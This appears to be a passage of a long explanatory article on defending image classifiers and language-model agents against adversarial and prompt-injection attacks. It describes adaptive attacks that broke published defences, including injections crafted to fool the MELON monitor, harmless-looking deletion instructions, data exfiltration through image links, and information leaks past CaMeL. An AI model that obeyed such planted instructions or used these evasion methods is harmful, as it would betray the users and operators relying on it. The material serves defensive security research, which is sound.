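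"Adversarial example" describes how an input produces a wrong output from a model, while "prompt injection" describes an outsider's content gaining authority it shouldn't have. The photograph is both, and the flattering product description is at most an adversarial example. The email about oranges is certainly an injection. Whether it is also an adversarial example depends on whether mistaking a stranger for the user is the same kind of error as mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

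In some systems, the two attacks happen one after the other. Wu, Shah and colleagues attacked shopping agents that used a captioner. The seller's picture was an adversarial example for the captioner, and the caption could then act as an injection on the main model. A more robust captioner would have stopped this attack at the first step, and a main model that ignored instructions in captions might have stopped it at the second.

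There is less evidence about pictures that trigger actions directly. CrossMPI changed which question a model answered, but it targeted open models and injected harmless tasks. Of the 37 papers Wang and colleagues surveyed, only three study injections hidden from sight in what the agent looks at, and all three use handmade methods rather than optimisation.

Training a model to ignore written commands in data may not stop a pixel pattern that contains none, and making an image encoder robust to such patterns does nothing to stop commands written in an email. Checking the model's tool requests can cover both attacks, because a request looks the same whether a sentence or a pixel pattern produced it.

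## Hardening models and testing them against adaptive attackers

Developers can try to make a model resist attacks through adversarial training, which means generating attacks against the model, pairing each one with the correct response, and training on the pairs. For an image classifier, a pair is an altered photograph and its true label. For an agent, it might be a planted email and the actions that finish the user's task while ignoring the email's instructions. For images, adversarial training has held up better than most other defences, but only when the training attacks are strong and change as the model changes. This kind of training is much harder to arrange for language models.

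### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal for an image classifier as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets represents the attacker's search for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The developer chooses the parameters θ of *f* so that this worst-case loss is low on average.

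Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates the solution with PGD. It takes a batch of photographs, runs PGD on them against the current parameters, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs. It runs PGD again for the next batch because the old attacks were computed against the previous parameters. With seven steps of PGD, each adjustment takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

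A developer could avoid most of that computation by using FGSM, which takes a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a failure of this approach on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on plain FGSM examples with ε = 8/255 labelled 84.89% of unaltered photographs correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. With ε halved, the same procedure produced a network that labelled 61.58% correctly under attack. At 8/255, training had curved the loss so that FGSM's single step produced harmless changes. The network would have seemed robust to anyone who tested it only with FGSM, even though other changes within the same limit still fooled it.

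Researchers therefore usually use AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly under attack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of complementary attacks that includes Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradients. It often gives a lower robust accuracy than PGD alone. One network in the same study was 51.31% accurate under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% accurate under AutoAttack.

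Adversarial training usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) compares methods on one CIFAR-10 architecture. The standard method scored 86.06% on unaltered photographs and 46.26% under AutoAttack. TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy against stability, scored 84.33% and 51.75%. A later refinement of TRADES scored 86.10% and 57.10%, so better training can raise robustness without further reducing accuracy.

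Larger networks and more training images have also helped. An ordinary network correctly labels about 95% of unaltered tiny photographs, but almost none when an attacker can alter them by up to ε = 8/255, a change that people barely notice. Under the same attack budget, a large network from October 2020 that trained on additional images scored 65.9%, and it scored 91.1% on unaltered photographs. The highest robust accuracy listed in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a collection of benchmark results, is 71.1%, for a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues that still mislabels nearly three in ten photographs under attack.

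Hardening a model protects it mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A network hardened against small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on the object or turns the picture sideways.

### Randomised smoothing

A network's accuracy under AutoAttack can't rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead, though a narrow one. The developer doesn't rely on a single answer from the network:

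1. Add random noise to every brightness value of the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and ask the network for a label.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with fresh noise and answer with the most frequent label.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower estimate *p* of the probability that noise produces that label.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if *p* is above one half, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the answer, where

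*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who adds δ to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the network sees nearly the same mixture of pictures as before. In the worst case, the label's probability falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), whatever the network looks like inside. It reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals *R*.

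Suppose σ is 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is 0.99. Then *R* is about 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, well outside this radius. If every value changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of only up to about 2.7/255. With σ = 1 and the same *p*, the radius would be 2.33, but noise that strong would obscure the photograph, and the network could hardly keep *p* at 0.99.

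The certificate guarantees that small changes won't alter the label, but the label may be wrong, as when the smoothed classifier takes a panda for a gibbon. There is also a small chance, usually set at 0.1%, that the random samples were unrepresentative and the calculated radius is too large. The guarantee covers only changes up to size *R*. Turning four brightness values from black to white has an L2 size of 2, so even a small sticker falls outside the radius in the example.

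This limits how well the method can protect an agent. An attacker may plant an instruction in an email by adding a whole paragraph, and a guarantee about small changes to the original email doesn't cover that.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

Many researchers looked for defenses that needed less computation than adversarial training. One idea was to let the classifier make mistakes and train a detector to notice altered pictures. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and got past all of them. A detector is usually another neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can add its score to the loss and search for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector.

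Other defences seemed to stop gradient attacks only because they made the gradient useless. For example, a defence might round brightness values to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a change, although a slightly larger change still fools the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. Their attack kept the rounding when it ran the network forwards and ignored it when computing the gradient. For defences that altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations, as Athalye's group had done for printed objects. They found that seven of nine recent defences against white-box attacks relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training with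 PGD was among the few methods that held up.

After that, researchers who proposed defences began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had gone through such tests, and circumvented all of them. No single attack worked on every defence, so they had to study each one, find the part it depended on, and often simplify the published attack.

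These failures are why security researchers distrust a low attack success rate on its own. The rate depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence, and its designers have little reason to try as hard as an attacker would.

### The same cycle with language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeated this exercise for language models. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

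Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data to keep the model on task. Six others add checks outside the model. Protect AI's detector, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor filter text for signs of an attack. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. DataSentinel, the detector with the secret answer, works on a similar principle.

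The researchers tested seven of these defences on AgentDojo with a fixed injection text from the benchmark and with an evolutionary search that could try up to 800 texts per scenario:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
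| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The difference was largest for Spotlighting on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model with its own defensive training, where the attack success rate rose from 1% under the fixed attack to 99% under the search. With Spotlighting or sandwiching, the search reached a success rate of at least 95% on three of the four models tested.

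The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, and the search did worse against it than against the other models. So the choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. But the search still broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, while a developer who had run only the fixed attack would have measured a 0% success rate. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the search's success rate further.

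When the search worked, it also took few attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median before the first success ranged from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard.

The filters failed because the search could use their scores as feedback, which is also why image detectors had failed in 2017. Many of the successful texts also looked harmless. One presented deleting a file as a routine step in a new company policy, and a filter that blocked such sentences would block a lot of real office mail. PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but adding it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

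MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search broke it 76% of the time without that knowledge. When the researchers gave the search a description of the defence, it found texts that told the agent to behave differently if it was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. A standard objection to secrecy in computer security is that a design stays secret only until someone publishes it or works it out.

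Three defences train the model on attacks. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign teach it to ignore instructions in data, and Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every test against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. It also beat RPO, an optimised prompt meant to block jailbreaks, 98% of the time.

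Nasr and colleagues compare these results with training image classifiers on FGSM examples. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train mostly on attacks built from templates, and they don't adapt those attacks to the model as it changes during training. For images, the only methods that have given lasting robustness search for the strongest attack on the current model at every training step. Doing this for an agent takes a lot of compute, because trying each attack means running a language model through a whole task, often with many tool calls.

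Automated attackers can also exploit flaws in the scoring. In the StruQ test, the attacker model was supposed to make the target print a chosen word. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without testing the defence, because language models tend to continue repetitions. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

The attack rates show what a determined attacker can do with hundreds of tries, feedback after each one and plenty of computing power. A criminal who sends one email and never sees the result has a much harder job. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but they argue that a defence isn't robust if it fails against any adaptive attack.

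### The contest

Human attackers did even better than the search. The researchers offered $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants. Each of the 40 challenges combined a user task and an injection task from AgentDojo. Participants wrote the planted text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The organisers disguised the models' names and didn't tell participants which defences were in use. Shorter texts scored more points, so participants kept refining attacks that already worked.

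According to the researchers, participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. But most individual submissions failed. In the Spotlighting challenge, between 0.4% and 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 43.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Three people tried all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The best of them succeeded in 75%, the search in 69%, and the other two people in fewer. As a group, the participants therefore succeeded in every scenario largely because hundreds of people tried different ideas, while the search had a single run per scenario.

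### Training on more attacks can leave an agent weaker

If fixed collections of old attacks are too narrow, a developer might train an attacker model to generate thousands of new attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better attacker produces better training data. It used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write injections through reinforcement learning.

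Both generators attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection. They attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in training and recorded the worst result of the three. The copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

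They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies prerecorded correct actions instead of learning from rewards:

| Model and training method | Worst case after RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst case after PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
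| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is large. The other three amount to one or two tasks. On Llama-8B the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that more successful attacks always make better training data, but only weak evidence that they make it worse. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages describe known weak spots rather than typical use.

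He and colleagues think that the generators kept reusing a few tricks. A generator gets the same reward for an old trick as for a new one, so if telling an agent that the user's task is already finished works once, the generator can reuse that idea on many other tasks. Both generators include some incentive for variety, but it is based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their generator could satisfy this incentive by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

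He and colleagues instead measured variety of method by having a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. Another language model rated how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, and the researchers converted this rating to a score *E* between 0 and 1. On attacks from an unrelated source, the score for RL-Hammer's strategies on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early.

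### PIPETTE's own defence

PIPETTE uses this score to reward its attack generator for finding new strategies:

reward = *s* · (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. An attack that works by a familiar trick has an *E* near 1 and gets almost no reward. The researchers rebuild the list of strategies at regular intervals, so a new trick soon counts as familiar. The generator collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith did, and training on them by reinforcement learning lowered the worst case to 20.0%. With fine-tuning it fell to 2.5%. A large collection evidently does no harm if the attacks in it are varied.

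The second half of PIPETTE changes how the agent learns. An agent can avoid every injection by stopping whenever a document looks suspicious, but then it leaves the user's task unfinished. Fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks lowered the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to 29.90%. To prevent this loss, He and colleagues train the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest data contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request.

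They also reward single tokens instead of judging only the finished task. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is planted. For every token the agent writes, the program therefore computes

*r* = log [ *p*(token | told to ignore the planted text) / *p*(token | told to obey it) ]

*r* is positive for tokens that fit the user's task and negative for tokens that fit the attacker's, so the agent can learn which step went wrong. With both changes, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before any training, and Llama-8B returned to 41.24%.

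Fixed attacks succeeded against the finished agents less than 0.5% of the time on average for both small models. He and colleagues also ran two adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. The stronger was the evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues' study:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
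| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none tested | 10.0% |

The drop from 92.5% to 10% is impressive, but the search was weaker than the original. Its attacker was a model with 4 billion parameters, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 attempts, and beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time. The small attacker succeeded 12.5% of the time against the Llama-8B version, and only 17.5% against Llama-8B with no defence. The models differ, so we can't compare these figures directly, but they suggest that a stronger attacker would succeed more often against PIPETTE too. The searches also had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, whereas the attacks that broke the thirteen image defences in 2020 were carefully tailored to them.

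He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might raise the rates and that nobody has checked the grader's ratings against human judgement. They also collected all the attacks against the original model before hardening it, so the training did not address weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. In terms of the min-max problem, PIPETTE does one thorough search for attacks, which is the inner part, and then trains the model against them once, which is the outer part.

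OpenAI has gone further towards solving both together. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained by self-play. GPT-Red attacks while other models learn to resist it, so both sides keep changing (InternetUA, *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, it succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In a trial on an agent running a vending machine, it lowered the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. According to Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 and has not released the attacker.

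GPT-Red outperformed human attackers, reversing the result of the 2025 contest. The two tests had different targets and rules, but automated attackers may be catching up with humans on language models, as they did long ago on images. If so, developers can test and train models against strong attacks far more cheaply than by running a contest.

### What a success rate per attempt means

A success rate can refer to one attempt or to a whole series, and the two can differ enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

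1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that follows only 1% of injections is still vulnerable to repeated attacks. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance is 26% if the agent follows 0.3% of injections, and almost 10% if it follows 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in a hundred and never on the others. Its average failure rate is 1%, but sending the same attack 100 times against one of the safe tasks achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work. The attacker can also succeed less often than predicted if a defender blocks the sender after a few suspicious messages. The formula is most realistic when an attacker sends one message to many users, since each has a different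 task and nobody sees all the attempts.

In PIPETTE's worst result, at least one of about 250 attempts worked on 10% of tasks. A model that fails in 10% of single attempts is far more vulnerable, because under the formula an attacker would need only seven tries for an even chance of success.

### How current models fare

Developers now report very low failure rates on their own tests. GPT-5.6 failed only 0.05% of OpenAI's difficult tests of direct injection, according to InternetUA, and OpenAI writes that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests of robustness. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's figures of 7 October 2026 for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure matters more for an agent that reads email, and about one indirect injection in 35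 succeeded. For the reasons above, the same injection may succeed more or less often than that against a particular user.

The gap between the two figures is plausible because a model can resist a direct injection just by ranking the developer's instructions above the user's, whereas an indirect injection is mixed with data that the agent needs for its task.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate on a fixed set of tests and still have a serious weakness. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test that Anthropic commissioned for the automatic mode of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for this agent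 and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. His web page led the agent to run his code through steps that each looked like a reasonable way to finish the user's task, without ever telling it to do anything harmful.

The 720 runs were samples of 72 scenarios that somebody had thought of beforehand. If they had been independent samples of all possible attacks, zero successes would have meant with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.4%. But Rehberger's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so the test gave no information about it. The same limit applies to OpenAI's percentages, however many cases they include.

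Independent testers have tried to measure models under more varied attacks. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, held one from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 ranked models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant, in 11.4%. Success rates against models that went on sale in the same year can therefore differ by a factor of almost forty. These rates include jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. They also average over people of very different skill, so an expert would probably need fewer attempts than they suggest.

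*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark with successful injections against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, other benchmarks would have given this model a perfect score. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its claim is consistent with what happened in tests of Claude Code, where a new attack worked after every attack in a standard set had failed.

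Jailbreak tests show a similar spread between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, whereas less than $300 was enough to defeat those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This ranking doesn't apply to prompt injection, because a model that refuses dangerous requests from its user may still obey a harmless-looking instruction in an email. Measuring cost has an advantage over counting failures, because it shows how much effort a successful attack takes.

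### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models can reason privately at length before they answer. The contest results don't show that this consistently helps them resist prompt injection, although it might help a model notice that an instruction came from an email. Participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash both without extended reasoning and with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens. In the five challenges without an added defence, the reasoning version followed the attacker more often in three and less often in two. Reasoning lowered the success rate per submission from 28.8% to 10.7% in one challenge and raised it from 2.9% to 12.8% in another. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, success rates at low and medium reasoning effort always differed by less than one percentage point.

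These comparisons are rough because participants chose which models to attack and how much effort to spend, so a higher rate may reflect better attackers. Still, extra reasoning might not help by itself. Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake planted text for their own thoughts if it imitates the style of their reasoning, and a model that relies more on its reasoning may be more exposed to such imitations.

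Reasoning about the right question seems to help more than reasoning for longer. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards only for completing the task, one type of fixed attack succeeded 3.57% of the time, and the agent completed 45.48% of users' tasks under attack. Adding the two checks, on instructions in the data and on the purpose of each tool call, lowered the attack success rate only slightly, to 2.38%, but raised task completion to 56.90%. The main benefit was that the agent could ignore the planted instruction and continue the user's task.

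## Limiting what a deceived model can do

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol still followed about one indirect injection in 35. A developer can't know beforehand which injection will work, but can limit what happens when one does. Vassilev and colleagues note that no current defence fully protects a model. They suggest designing applications on the assumption that injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted content, either by dividing the work among several models with different permissions or by letting the model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

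### Measures around the agent

The simplest measures do not change the model. The table shows how four of them apply to the email that asks an AI assistant to add a calendar entry about oranges.

| Measure | Where it acts | Effect on the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The tools the agent has | Without a calendar tool, the agent can't add the entry |
| Keeping private data, untrusted content and outward communication apart | The combination of tools and data | The agent might still add the entry, but can't send the user's mail to the stranger |
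| Human confirmation | Just before the software executes a request | The user sees an entry they didn't ask for and refuses it |
| Logging | After the action | The entry appears, but someone can trace and undo it |

Least privilege works best when the permissions fit the task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, a system that derives a minimal set of permissions from the user's request and enforces it on every later tool call. If the user asked for a summary of unread mail, the agent would have permission only to read the inbox.

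To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, read the attacker's instructions, and have a way to send the data out. Removing the agent's "send" command is not enough to block the last of these. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, points out that an agent can put stolen data into the web address of an image. When the user's device loads the image, the data goes to the attacker's server.

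Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" guideline, which Willison wrote about in November 2025, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. These properties can be hard to count. In the Cline intrusion, the agent had no permission to publish anything, but it shared a cache with the job that had that permission.

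Human confirmation would stop most attacks if people read every request carefully, but Willison expected in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Even careful users can miss things. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that most people can't judge a shell command, that checking an email through a voice interface is hard, and that an attacker can hide stolen data in a draft using invisible characters.

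One remedy is to ask the user less often. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose three tiers of checks. Reading open data needs only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and payments and outgoing emails need full approval. They don't test this scheme on an agent.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) recommends logging suspected injections and alerting an operator, although logging alone does not block an attack. In the Cline case, Bargury could trace the attack only because an independent archive had kept the deleted issue.

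### The two-model pattern

All these measures leave one model reading both the user's request and the stranger's text. Willison's 2023 proposal divides the work between two models. A privileged model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

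1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
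5. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but the model that reads the email can't call tools. Willison allows one exception to the rule about hiding text, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. Software can then check that its answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats the protection. An attacker can also use a distorted summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

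Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to look up the address, so an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then makes only the tool calls that the user wanted, but it sends the document to the attacker.

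### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Agents built this way cannot carry out arbitrary tasks.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through planted data |
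| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values in the program |
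| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database query, but not the reply |

A fixed plan protects less when its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files with two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction can't add a third command, but it might get the assistant to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is, say, a tax document. A malicious file can then affect only how the assistant treats that file.

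Much of the protection here comes from restricting the model's answers. If a deceived model can only answer yes or no, the attacker controls only that choice, whereas a free-text answer can carry a new injection to whatever model reads it next.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, follows the "code, then execute" pattern and adds a check on every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python:

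1. Fetch the latest email and call it *email*.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in *email*, accept only something in the format of an email address, and call it *address*.
3. Send the reminder to *address*.

An interpreter, again ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches tags to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources:

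sources(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

Since *address* comes from *email*, it carries the tag of whoever wrote the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags and allows or denies the call. In this example, the policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't trusted, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't make the agent call a tool that the program doesn't call, and that a value from an untrusted source can't reach a tool whose policy forbids it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally states the first guarantee for two-model agents: an injection can't add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

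Neither part depends on a model recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording a request for a forbidden call hundreds of times. Willison welcomed CaMeL for this reason. He had criticised defences that add more AI because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, the tags are accurate and the policies are right.

### What the protection costs

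Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Later tests by other groups found lower rates. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) both ran all 97 user tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with two models.

| Test of CaMeL with its policies on | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
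|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The completion rates aren't directly comparable because the models, policies and adaptations differ. Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policies switched off, which separates their effect from that of fixing the program in advance. Without the policies, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with GPT-5.2, and 1 of 240 attacks succeeded. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 71%, and 4 of 382 attacks succeeded. On this test, fixing the program in advance stopped nearly every attack. Adding the policies stopped the rest but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half.

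The policies matter more than they appear to in this comparison. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so separation alone defeats the attack. AgentDojo's injection tasks also predate CaMeL. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to change a value in a call the user wanted, and only the policies can stop that.

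Tasks also fail for reasons other than policies. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the program didn't do what the user had asked, which a better planning model might fix. CaMeL and the researchers' own checker both blocked another 17 harmless tasks. CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task.

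Defences may hinder real work more than AgentDojo indicates, because most of its tasks are fully specified in the user's request. In Wang and colleagues' AgentPI benchmark, the agent has to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some had looked good on earlier benchmarks because they shut out information from the environment that the tasks hardly needed.

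### Gaps in CaMeL and later versions

Garby and colleagues found ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and a program sets a flag with a public tag to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the flag keeps its public tag even though its value now reveals the secret. The program can then leak the secret by sending an email only when the flag is "rich".

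CaMeL's tracking also doesn't cover its retry loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker can't simply use planted text to write a program that leaks secrets this way, because the planning model never reads that text. But with these gaps, CaMeL doesn't fully guarantee confidentiality.

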